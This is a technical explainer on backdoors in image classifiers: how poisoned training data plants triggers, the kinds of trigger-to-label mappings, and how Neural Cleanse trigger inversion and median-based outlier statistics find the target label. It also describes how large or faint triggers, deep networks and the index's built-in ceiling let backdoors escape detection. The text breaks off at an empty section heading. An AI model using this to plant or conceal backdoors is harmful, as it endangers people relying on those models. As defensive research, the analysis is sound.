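# Finding a backdoor's target label by outlier detection, and why it fails when there are many targets or restricted sources

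## Backdoored classifiers and the mappings an attacker can choose

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour trained into the model. The classifier handles ordinary pictures as its user expects, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns a label that the attacker chose in advance. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first such attack to 2017. Researchers have since built scanners that examine a trained model for a backdoor and try to identify the attacker's chosen label. How hard this is depends a good deal on which classes of picture the attacker makes the trigger act on and which label it gives each of them.

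### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

An image classifier uses a picture's pixels to compute a probability for each possible class, and it outputs the most probable class as the label. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often millions of numbers. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the model's outputs and the labels people have already given to a set of pictures. The developer then measures accuracy on pictures held back from training.

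The algorithm treats every label as correct, so anyone who can add pictures to the training set can teach the model a false rule. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this to a model that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of each sign, and changed the labels to "speed limit". Then they trained the model on the copies together with the normal images. Adding doctored examples to the training set is called poisoning.

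The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. With a small picture of a bomb in place of the square, the rate was 94.2%, and with a flower it was 93.7%. The three poisoned models averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without poisoned data, so they would probably all have passed an ordinary accuracy test. However, the bomb model's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the unpoisoned model, and a user who had both models might have noticed the drop. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the yellow-square model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

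In this attack, the yellow square is the trigger. The source class, which is the true class of the picture carrying the trigger, is "stop". The target label, which the backdoor makes the model return, is "speed limit". A label is infected if it is the target of at least one backdoor in the model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker intended, here 90.3%.

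*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which also make a classifier err. An adversarial example is a change computed for one image. It usually fails on other images, but it doesn't require the model to have been tampered with. A backdoor's trigger works on many images, but only because someone altered the model first. The trigger can be small. In the paper's experiment on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, it was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a 32 by 32 image, covering 1.6% of the image. The attack success rate was 97.4%, and accuracy on clean signs was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a model without the backdoor.

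A trigger can be a patch or a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The definitions below allow any fixed rule for altering an image.

### What the scanner has to work with

The person who needs to find a backdoor often did not train the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a US intelligence research programme that concentrated on inspecting models after training for this reason. Many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt a model that someone else trained, and see little or none of the original training data. Adapting a model does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model to recognise Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

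Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, a paper named after the detector it introduces, spell out what such a defender lacks:

- The defender does not know beforehand whether anyone attacked the model.
- There is no access to the training set, and no example of a picture with the trigger on it.
- There is no clean model for the same task to compare with. (Anyone who had one could simply use it.)
- The number of source classes and the rule that assigns targets to them are both unknown.

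The defender still has the trained model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. In their experiments, Xiang and colleagues used 10 or 20 images per class, depending on the type of trigger, or 100 to 200 images in total for a ten-class model. Wang, Yao and colleagues also assume the defender has enough computing power to run and modify the model.

A scanner with only the model is in a harder position than some backdoor defences assume, because it cannot search the training data for poisoned images. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), for example, assumes that the defender has both the model and the training data.

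A detection method has to determine whether the model is infected and, if so, at which label. The label matters because a user may want to repair the model instead of throwing it away, and can then direct the repair at that label. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that replacing a model can be difficult when the task is unusual or when only one supplier has a suitable base model.

They also assume that most labels in an infected model stay uninfected, reasoning that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed is unlikely to risk putting many backdoors into one model. That is plausible, but it is a guess about which of quite a few options the attacker will choose.

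### Mappings on a ten-class example

Take a sign classifier with ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. A mapping can be written as a set of ordered pairs (s, t), each meaning "pictures of class s, once they carry the trigger, should get label t". Xiang and colleagues use such sets to define what they call an X2X attack, where each X stands for an arbitrary number of classes. The attack consists of a trigger function δ, which turns a picture x into its triggered version δ(x), and a set A of pairs that meets two conditions:

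1. In every pair (s, t), s and t are different classes.
2. No two different pairs in A have the same source class.

If the classifier is f, a perfectly successful attack makes f(δ(x)) equal t for every pair (s, t) in A and every picture x of class s, while leaving f(x) correct on clean pictures. The attacker can optimise the trigger for this, but a fixed trigger and ordinary training on the poisoned data are usually enough.

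Under the second condition, one trigger can give each source class only one target. If A contained both (3, 0) and (3, 7), the classifier would have to return both label 0 and label 7 for the same triggered picture of class 3, but it returns only one label per picture. So with ten classes, a single trigger can use at most ten of the 90 possible pairs.

With ten classes, an attacker can leave each class out of the attack or map it to any of the nine others. That gives ten options per class and just under ten billion possible mappings for one trigger. Most of the mappings attackers have tried fall into a few kinds.

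The best-known type is the all-to-one backdoor, where one trigger makes the classifier assign inputs from every other class to a single label. With label 0 as the target, A = {(1, 0), (2, 0), …, (9, 0)}, so the classifier labels any sign with the sticker as class 0.

An attacker who wants several targets can plant several such backdoors in the same model, each with its own trigger. This is a separate-trigger backdoor. With three targets it needs three sets:

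- trigger 1: every other class to label 0, or {(1, 0), (2, 0), …, (9, 0)}
- trigger 2: every other class to label 1, or {(0, 1), (2, 1), …, (9, 1)}
- trigger 3: every other class to label 2, or {(0, 2), (1, 2), (3, 2), …, (9, 2)}

Each set obeys the one-target rule, but combining them would break it because class 5 appears with three different targets. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat this attack as outside the X2X family. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents a working version with three triggers, each hidden in a different image channel and tied to its own target. The attacker chooses the target at the time of use by choosing the channel.

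An all-to-all backdoor also uses one trigger, but the target label depends on the image's true class. Usually each class maps to the next, so A = {(0, 1), (1, 2), …, (8, 9), (9, 0)}. Gu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a small bright mark in the corner as the trigger, and the model gave more than 99% of the marked digits the intended label. Every label is infected, but each is the target for only one source class.

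The all-to-X backdoor is the general case. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines it as splitting the classes into X groups and giving each group its own target label. With X = 2, an attacker might map classes 0 to 4 to label 7 and classes 5 to 9 to label 2.

A source-specific backdoor also uses one trigger, but the trigger works only on classes the attacker chooses. The smallest example is A = {(3, 0)}, which has one source class, while A = {(3, 0), (5, 0)} has two. Tang and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that misidentifies a corrupt system administrator as the CEO when he wears the trigger, but correctly recognises anyone else wearing it. To make the trigger selective, they add cover samples to the training set, which are images of other classes that carry the trigger but keep their true labels.

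The set A lists the mappings an attacker wants, but a trained model may learn others too. In the stop-sign attack in *BadNets*, A contains only the pair (stop, speed limit), which makes the attack appear source-specific. *BadNets* does not report how the model classified a warning sign with a yellow square on it, so its results cannot settle whether the trigger affected only stop signs.

The table shows what each mapping is meant to do with ten classes. The last column gives the number of the other nine classes that a single trigger sends to one infected label.

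| Mapping | Triggers | Infected labels | Share of other classes sent to each infected label by one trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 1 | 1 | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Separate-trigger, N targets | N | N | 9 of 9 (100%), by that label's own trigger |
| All-to-all | 1 | 10 | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| All-to-X, with X = 2 equal groups | 1 | 2 | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Source-specific, k source classes | 1 | 1 | k of 9 (11% if k = 1) |

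The 11% for all-to-all attacks shrinks as the number of classes grows. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, it would be 1 of 42, or about 2.4%. Xiang and colleagues also test mixed cases, for example attacks with five source classes and five target classes out of ten, which leave half the classes alone but still infect several labels.

Attack names in this literature are unreliable. One attack with several targets is called "One-to-N", which suggests a single trigger, but Wang, Tian and colleagues count its patches of different intensity as distinct triggers and treat it as several all-to-one attacks combined. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) classifies the "each class moves up by one" attack as single-target because any given source class can reach only one target. It is safer to classify attacks by what determines the target. In a separate-trigger backdoor, the attacker picks the target by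 choosing a trigger, so a sign of class 3 could become 0, 1 or 2. In an all-to-all backdoor, the target depends on the picture's own class, so a sign of class 3 can only become 4.

Spreading one trigger over many targets makes the attack harder, because the model must recognise both the trigger and the true class of the picture. Wang, Tian and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 0.2% of the training data poisoned. The attack success rate was 87.8% for all-to-one, 50.7% with five targets and 43.8% with ten. They suspected that careless assignment of targets was partly responsible, so they grouped classes that look alike to a model, such as cats and dogs, and gave each group a target that looks very different, such as trucks. With five targets and the same amount of poison, the success rate rose to 73.0%, and with 1% of the data poisoned it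 reached 87.7%.

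## How trigger inversion gives each label a size

With an all-to-one backdoor, applying the same small change to almost any image makes the model output the target label. A scanner can test for this without knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse treats each label in turn as a possible target and reconstructs the smallest trigger that sends images of all the other classes to it. This step is label-wide inversion, and the size of the reconstructed trigger is the label's trigger norm. A label whose norm is far below the others is the suspected target.

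### Why an infected label should have a small trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues think of a classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. In a clean model, the images of one class lie some distance from the region of another, so a single change that moves images of every class into the same region has to be large. After poisoned training, an image with the trigger lands in the target's region whatever else it contains, so the change needed to move nearly any image there is no larger than the trigger.

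To put this exactly, let |T| be the size of a trigger whose target is label t, and let δ(i→t) be the smallest change that gives every image of class i the label t. Observation 1 in the paper is:

δ(i→t) ≤ |T|

The trigger already does the job, so the smallest change that does it can't be larger. If the trigger works on every class, the same argument covers all the classes at once, and δ(all→t), the smallest single change that sends images of any class to t, is also at most |T|. Observation 2 adds a comparison with the other labels, where ≪ means "far smaller than":

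δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ the smallest δ(all→i) for any other label i

Wang, Yao and colleagues expect the trigger to be far smaller than the change other labels need, because an attacker who wants to avoid notice will keep it small. This isn't logically necessary, but they checked it on six infected models with one target label each. Four used poisoned data, as in *BadNets*. The other two came from the team that invented the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to excite particular neurons (the model's internal units). In all six, the infected label's norm was well below that of every clean label. Wang, Tian and colleagues also found that the target's norm was clearly the lowest when their attack had a single target.

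The argument assumes that the trigger works from every source class. If the trigger only works from class 3 to label 0, Observation 1 still limits δ(3→0), but not the change needed to move the other eight classes to label 0 as well. For that case, Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each source-target pair separately.

The argument also assumes that the other labels are clean. Observation 2 compares t with every other label, so a second infected label with a small trigger would break the inequality. In practice the method only needs most labels to be clean, because it compares each norm with the median rather than the smallest.

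### The search for the smallest trigger

The search needs a formula that can describe a patch of any shape and colour. Wang, Yao and colleagues use a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. They combine these with an image x to get the stamped image x′:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its own colour, and where it is 1, the pixel takes the pattern's colour. Values in between mix the two. If a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern has brightness 40 and the mask is 0.25, the new brightness is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. The attacks that the paper's method was designed to detect used only 0s and 1s in their masks, but fractional values let an algorithm adjust the mask a little at a time.

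The trigger norm is the L1 norm of the mask, |m|, which is the sum of its entries. A solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16, as does a mask with entries of 0.1 over 160 pixels. The pattern's colours don't affect the norm.

For a candidate label t, a classifier f and a set X of clean images, the search chooses m and Δ to minimise the following over the images in X:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label t. It is about 0.69 when that probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. Lowering ℓ makes the trigger more effective, lowering |m| makes it smaller, and the weight λ sets the balance between the two. Adam, a standard training algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the mask and the pattern to reduce the total, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

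If λ is too large, the search produces a tiny trigger that rarely works. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with label t. In the lead author's released code (Wang 2018, *visualizer.py*), λ starts at zero, so at first only effectiveness counts. After ten steps in a row with at least 99% success, λ takes a preset starting value. From then on, ten more successful steps raise it by 50% and ten unsuccessful ones lower it by about 46%, given the multiplier of 1.5 listed in the file. The code returns the smallest mask that reached 99%. If none did, it returns the mask from the last step, whose size isn't really comparable with the sizes for other labels.

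The 99% rule makes the norms comparable. Every label gets a trigger that works about equally well, so the difference between labels has to appear in the trigger's size. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests backdoor detectors on versions of the image-and-text model CLIP. Under four different attacks, the reconstructed triggers for infected labels succeeded on 99.3% to 99.5% of images, within one percentage point of the triggers for clean labels, but their masks were smaller by 13,000 to 20,000. *CLIP-Inspector* treats the equal success rates as a weakness of Neural Cleanse because they don't show which label is infected. That is true, but the rates are equal by design, and Neural Cleanse uses only the norm to tell the labels apart.

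Wang, Yao and colleagues used the training images as X in most of their experiments, but a defender may not have those images. They repeated the detection tests with half of the test images instead. The tests still flagged all six infected models and none of the matching clean models.

The mask variable and elaborate penalty terms became standard in later work on backdoor inversion, according to *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023). That paper's method uses neither and can recover a trigger from one image.

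### How reconstructed triggers compare with the planted ones

The experimenters knew the planted triggers, so they could compare them with the reconstructions. The norms for the six models are below. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and the last four models recognise faces.

| Model | Norm of planted trigger | Norm of reconstructed trigger | Reconstructed as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
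| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

All the reconstructions are smaller than the originals, as Observation 1 allows. They work at least as well, with attack success rates above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the planted triggers. In the first four models, the reconstruction appeared in the same place as the planted white square and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing and others had the wrong colour. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute these differences to the model, which may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and to the penalty on the mask, which removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

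In the two Trojan models, the reconstructed trigger was in a different part of the image from the original and looked nothing like it. The inversion had found another, much smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute this to how the Trojan Attack tunes particular neurons, which makes the model respond to a wider range of triggers than the attacker intended.

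They also listed, for each model, the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for the planted trigger and for the reconstructed one, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the four *BadNets*-style models, but 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan models. This matters for repair because when they used the reconstructed trigger to choose 30% of the neurons in Trojan Square for removal, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

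Inversion recovers a small pattern that produces the target label, though it may not be the attacker's pattern. That is enough to find the infected label, because detection uses only the pattern's size. Because each run recovers one pattern, a label gets one size even if it has several triggers. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions on GTSRB, all with the same target, and a single run found only one of them. They needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

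The search may also miss the smallest pattern, which is a harder problem. Observation 1 limits only the true minimum, so an algorithm that stops early can return a larger pattern. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, argue that this happens often, because the formula multiplies the mask by the pattern and the search has to adjust both at once. The search can get stuck where every small adjustment makes the trigger worse, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Their alternative drops the mask and penalises changes to the pixels directly.

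Tao and colleagues tried both methods on a clean CIFAR-10 model, looking for a trigger that makes it classify aeroplanes as dogs. Such a trigger is a natural backdoor, a small perturbation that causes a model nobody attacked to mistake one class for another. The Neural Cleanse search changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of test images. Their own search changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. The pixel counts exaggerate the difference in trigger size, since many Neural Cleanse mask values were below 0.1 and add little to an L1 norm. But those faint changes did contribute somewhat to the trigger's success, because the success rate fell quickly once enough of them were removed.

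The effect on detection was smaller. Tao and colleagues replaced the Neural Cleanse search in the K-arm scanner with their own and tested the scanner on 300 models from the TrojAI programme. Accuracy rose by 2%, from close to 90%. A loose estimate of the minimum usually does no harm if the infected label still comes out smallest by a wide margin. The better search helped more against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. It found the backdoor in all four of the WaNet models they downloaded, while Neural Cleanse found none.

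The type of network matters too. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested the released Neural Cleanse code on four large architectures with 19 to 152 layers. The planted trigger was a plain white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image, which should have been easy to recover. As the networks got deeper, the reconstruction looked less like the planted shape and more like the target class itself. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean model from the infected one only for the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one infected model for each combination of architecture and dataset, so the results don't give a reliable failure rate. They do cast doubt on how well the original Neural Cleanse results apply to deeper networks, since the deepest network in those experiments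 had 16 layers.

### Triggers too large to stand out

Observation 2 fails if the attacker's trigger is about as large as the change that clean labels need. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on GTSRB by enlarging the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The reconstructed trigger grew too. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14, about 19% of the image, the infected label's norm no longer stood out from the others. Its anomaly index, which measures how far a norm lies from the median, fell below the detection threshold.

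The largest trigger that can be detected varies by model, because it depends on the norms of the clean labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that these norms rise with the number of classes, since one pattern then has to override a greater variety of images. They could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST, which has ten classes, and up to 39% on YouTube Face, which has 1,283.

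They point out that a person is more likely to notice a large trigger. This is reassuring for solid squares but less so for faint patterns. On a 32 by 32 image, a pattern with a mask value of 0.2 everywhere has a norm of about 205, slightly more than the 196 of a 14 by 14 square, but could be much harder to see. Qiu and colleagues say that a transparent overlay of this kind can defeat several defences, including Neural Cleanse. The overlay doesn't always succeed, because the planted norm is only an upper limit and the model may respond to something smaller. In *CLIP-Inspector*, the infected label's mask was smallest, at 575, for the Blended attack, which mixes a pattern into the picture.

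Complicated trigger patterns hindered detection less than large ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, and detection still succeeded on all four datasets. It also succeeded with triangle and checkerboard triggers on GTSRB.

### The cost of scanning every label

Trigger inversion repeats the whole search for each label, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of labels. On YouTube Face, each label took an average of 14.6 seconds on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, and all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours. For the larger Trojan models, which have 2,622 labels, Wang, Yao and colleagues estimated that a full analysis would take up to 17 days.

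The search finds an approximate trigger in its first few iterations and spends the rest refining it, so they reduced the running time by first searching all the labels together for a short time. They ranked the labels by norm after each iteration and stopped once more than 50 of the 100 labels with the smallest norms had stayed the same from one iteration to the next, ten times in a row. This took 35 minutes. They then ran the full search on the 100 smallest labels, and on another 100 chosen at random to estimate how the norms of ordinary labels vary. That took another 44 minutes, for a total of 1.3 hours, a quarter of the original time.

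The shortcut still found the infected label, with almost the same anomaly index as the full scan. It would not suit a model with hundreds of infected labels, because most of them could fall outside the 100 that get the full search.

Large models remain slow to scan. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the Neural Cleanse search took about nine minutes per trigger, even though each trigger only had to work on one source class. At that speed, finding one trigger for each label would take more than six days. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on image models, saves time by running Neural Cleanse on only 100 of the 1,000 labels, always including the true target. A defender who doesn't know the target can't ensure it is included, and a random sample of 100 labels would miss it nine times out of ten.

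## How the median absolute deviation picks out one label

Trigger inversion produces one trigger norm per label. Some label has the smallest norm even in a clean model, so the scanner has to test whether the smallest norm is small enough to be suspicious. Because the defender has no clean model for comparison, Neural Cleanse compares each label's norm with those of the other labels in the same model.

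### From norms to an anomaly index

Suppose a ten-class model has these norms, in order of size:

12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 66, 69, 73, 84

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, makes the 12 look less unusual than it is, because the 12 itself inflates the standard deviation. The other nine norms have a standard deviation of 9.9, and including the 12 nearly doubles it to 19.0. The mean of all ten norms is 59.1, so the 12 lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

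Wang, Yao and colleagues use medians instead. The median is the middle value of a sorted list, or the midpoint of the two middle values in a list of even length, and here it is 61. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the values from their median. The ten distances, sorted, are 1, 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 23 and 49, so the MAD is 7. Without the outlier, the median would be 62 and the MAD still 7. A single extreme value hardly affects either number, although several infected labels can shift both enough to hide one another.

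The MAD is smaller than the standard deviation for most data. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives an estimate of the standard deviation. R Documentation's *Median Absolute Deviation* lists 1.4826 as the default factor in the statistical language R. R's function applies this factor before returning the result, so a number that a program labels "MAD" may already be scaled.

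The anomaly index of a label with norm n is:

index = |n − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For the label with norm 12, this is 49 / (1.4826 × 7), or 4.7. The label is 4.7 estimated standard deviations below the median.

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. It doesn't flag the label with norm 84, despite its index of 2.2, because a large norm means that images are unusually hard to push to that label, whereas a backdoor makes this easy. The scanner classifies a model as infected if it flags at least one label, so the result depends on the smallest norm.

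This comparison needs a reasonable number of labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that in a two-class model the index is always 0.67. The median is the midpoint of the two norms, so both lie at the same distance from it. The MAD equals that distance, so the index reduces to 1/1.4826. A backdoored model that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased would therefore pass the test however small its trigger was.

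The scanner works little better with three labels. The MAD is then the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring norms, so the scanner flags the label with the lowest norm whenever the lower gap is at least about three times the upper one. If clean norms were drawn uniformly at random from some range, this would happen in about a quarter of clean models.

### A worked example with 43 traffic signs

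The released Neural Cleanse code comes with an infected GTSRB model. For this model, the outlier program prints a median of 64.47, a MAD of 13.24 and an anomaly index of 3.65. It flags only label 33, whose norm is 16.12.

The distance from the median is 64.47 − 16.12 = 48.35, and 48.35 / 13.24 = 3.65. The printed MAD must therefore already include the factor 1.4826, as in R. Without that factor, the MAD is 13.24 / 1.4826 = 8.93. Multiplying the printed value by 1.4826 again would give an index of 2.46 and make the backdoor look much less conspicuous than it is.

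With a threshold of 2, the program flags any label whose norm is below 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38.0. Label 33's norm is far below that.

### Detection in the original experiments

All six infected models that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested had an anomaly index above 3, and all the matching clean models were below 2. The two Trojan models share the same clean original, so there were five different clean models.

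In four of the six infected models, the scanner flagged only the infected label. In the other two, it also flagged clean labels, 23 in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. The quicker scan of YouTube Face, which ran the full search on only 200 labels, flagged nine clean labels.

Wang, Yao and colleagues don't regard these false alarms as a problem in practice. The flagged labels are easier to reach than the others, which a user may want to know, and repairing them along with the infected label reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This argument is fair if the user intends to repair the model anyway, but weaker if the user wants to know which label the attacker targeted, because 23 of the 24 flags in YouTube Face were wrong. The user could instead pick the label with the smallest norm, which would have been correct in all six models, but this finds only one target per model.

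### What an index above 2 means

According to Wang, Yao and colleagues, a label with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. They also take an index above 3 to mean that the model has more than a 99.7% probability of being infected. Qiu and colleagues repeat the 95% figure, but as the probability that the whole model has a backdoor.

The percentages come from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre and 99.7% within three. They describe how often an ordinary value stays inside those limits. The probability that a value outside them comes from a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. Each percentage applies to a single value, but the scanner tests every label in the model.

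If the clean norms follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of them lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, and the scanner flags these. It ignores the 2.3% that lie as far above. With 43 labels, it would flag about one clean label per model on average. The probability that it flags none is 0.977⁴³, or about 37%, so it would classify about 63% of clean models as infected.

These false alarms make a flag much less informative than the 95% suggests. Suppose half of all 43-class models are infected and the scanner catches them all. It also flags 63% of the clean ones, so only about 61% of the flagged models are infected. In an infected model with one target label, the scanner would flag about one clean label along with the target, so only about half of the flags would be correct.

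The original results don't fit this calculation, though. If the norms in the clean YouTube Face model had followed a normal distribution, about 29 of its 1,283 labels should have had an index above 2 on the low side. None did, which would have had a probability of less than one in a trillion, so the norms must have had some other distribution.

False alarms may be rarer than the normal distribution predicts, probably because the norms are asymmetric. A norm can't be less than zero but has no comparable upper limit, so the distribution can have a long upper tail and a short lower one. The MAD combines distances on both sides of the median, so a wide spread among the large norms increases it, and clean labels on the lower side rarely fall two units below the median. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and cite later work showing that the MAD also works for asymmetric data. The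 MAD still measures spread in such data, but the 95% and 99.7% figures no longer apply.

The lower tail can also be longer than expected if a few clean labels are much easier to reach than the rest. A natural backdoor, for instance, can give a clean label a small norm, making it a real outlier that no attacker caused. In the infected YouTube Face model, the 23 wrongly flagged labels were 1.8% of the clean ones, fairly close to the 2.3% expected for a normal distribution. The shape of the distribution can apparently differ a lot between two models trained for the same task.

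Other researchers found more false alarms. Qiu and colleagues scanned four clean GTSRB models, and two of them, with 19 and 101 layers, had an index above 2. Xiang and colleagues set Neural Cleanse to a false alarm rate of 5%, but it wrongly flagged four of their ten clean CIFAR-10 models. At a true rate of 5%, four or more false alarms in ten models would occur about once in 1,000 trials. The false alarm rate was 10% on both GTSRB and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

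The highest rate was for a dataset with ten labels, not 43, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. A MAD computed from ten distances is a rough estimate. When it is too small, every label's index goes up, which may account for some of the CIFAR-10 false alarms.

### A threshold that rises with the number of labels

Xiang and colleagues object to any constant threshold because, as the number of clean values grows, the probability that at least one exceeds it approaches 100%. They instead set the threshold θ so that the probability of a false alarm anywhere in the model stays at a chosen level β.

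Let Φ(θ) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below θ. If N clean values are independent, the probability that all of them stay below θ is Φ(θ) raised to the power N. Setting this equal to 1 − β and solving for θ gives:

θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it takes a share of the distribution and returns the value with that share below it. For β = 0.05 and N = 43, (0.95)^(1/43) is about 0.9988, and the threshold is 3.04.

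The table shows what a normal distribution implies for four of the label counts in the original experiments.

| Labels | Clean labels flagged on average at threshold 2 | Clean models with at least one flag at threshold 2 | Threshold for a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (MNIST) | 0.2 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 (GTSRB) | 1.0 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 65 (PubFig) | 1.5 | 78% | 3.16 |
| 1,283 (YouTube Face) | 29 | nearly 100% | 3.94 |

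The threshold rises slowly, but the increase can still make the scanner miss some backdoors. In the GTSRB example, label 33 still passes the higher threshold, with an index of 3.65 against 3.04. But the largest norm the scanner would flag falls from 38.0 to 24.2, so an attacker could evade detection with a smaller trigger than before.

In YouTube Face, the infected model's index was 3.91 with the full scan and 3.92 with the quicker one. Both are just below the adjusted threshold of 3.94, so that threshold would have missed the backdoor. The quicker scan wouldn't justify a lower threshold, even though it searches fewer labels in full, because it still picks its candidates from all 1,283.

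The adjustment corrects for the number of labels, but it still treats the clean values as normal and independent. Norms from one model may well be related, since they all depend on the same weights. If their distribution has a short lower tail, as in the clean YouTube Face model, a higher threshold lowers the detection rate to prevent false alarms that would rarely have occurred. In UMD, Xiang and colleagues apply the formula to pairs of source and target classes instead of whole labels.

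### The ceiling on the anomaly index

A higher threshold also brings the scanner closer to a limit built into the index. For a norm n below the median, the index is (median − n) / (1.4826 × MAD). Since n can't be less than zero, no label on the low side can have an index above:

median / (1.4826 × MAD)

In the GTSRB example, this ceiling is 64.47 / 13.24, or about 4.9. A trigger that changed a single pixel would score slightly less.

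The ceiling falls as the norms vary more widely. If the MAD is more than about 34% of the median, the ceiling is below the threshold of 2, and even a label with a norm of zero would pass as clean. With a threshold of 3.04, this happens when the MAD exceeds 22% of the median, and with 3.94 when it exceeds 17%. In the GTSRB example the MAD is 14% of the median, so a label with a small enough norm would be flagged at any of these thresholds.

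The variation doesn't have to be extreme for this to matter. Suppose the norms have the same median as in the GTSRB example, 64.47, but the middle half of them range from 46 to 90. Suppose also that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, so the norms follow a log-normal one, with the short lower tail and long upper tail described above. The MAD is then about 21 and the ceiling is about 2.06. To exceed an index of 2, an infected label would need a norm below about 2, equivalent to replacing two pixels completely.

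Such a scanner would almost never raise a false alarm, since practically no clean label has a norm that small. A low false alarm rate on clean models is therefore little evidence that a scanner works unless it also finds backdoors in infected ones. The original Neural Cleanse tests included infected models, and indices above 3 show that the ceiling did not limit detection there.

### Using reciprocals instead of norms

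Taking the reciprocal of each norm, 1/n, before computing the median and the MAD removes the ceiling on the anomaly index. As n approaches zero, 1/n grows without limit, and so does the index. Xiang and colleagues do this in UMD so that unusually small triggers end up in the tail of the distribution.

In the ten-class example at the start of this section, the reciprocals of the norms have a median of 0.0164 and a MAD of 0.00184. The reciprocal of 12 is 0.0833, which gives an index of 24.5. The norm itself has an index of 4.7. If the smallest norm were 1 instead of 12, its index would be about 360 using reciprocals and 5.8 using the norms, just under the ceiling of 5.9.

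The same stretching affects clean labels with fairly small norms. If the second-smallest norm in the example were 40 instead of 52, its index would be 2.0 without reciprocals and 3.1 with them. The adjusted threshold for ten labels is 2.57, so the scanner would flag this label only if it used reciprocals. Reciprocals of normally distributed norms aren't normally distributed, so the 5% false alarm rate behind the threshold is only approximate.

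UMD uses both reciprocals and the adjusted threshold, but its false alarm rates were still above the intended 5%, at 10% for clean CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models and 20% for clean Imagenette models. Neural Cleanse did worse on CIFAR-10, equally well on GTSRB and better on Imagenette. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change, because UMD also selects a group of class pairs and judges them together.

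## Several target labels, each with its own trigger

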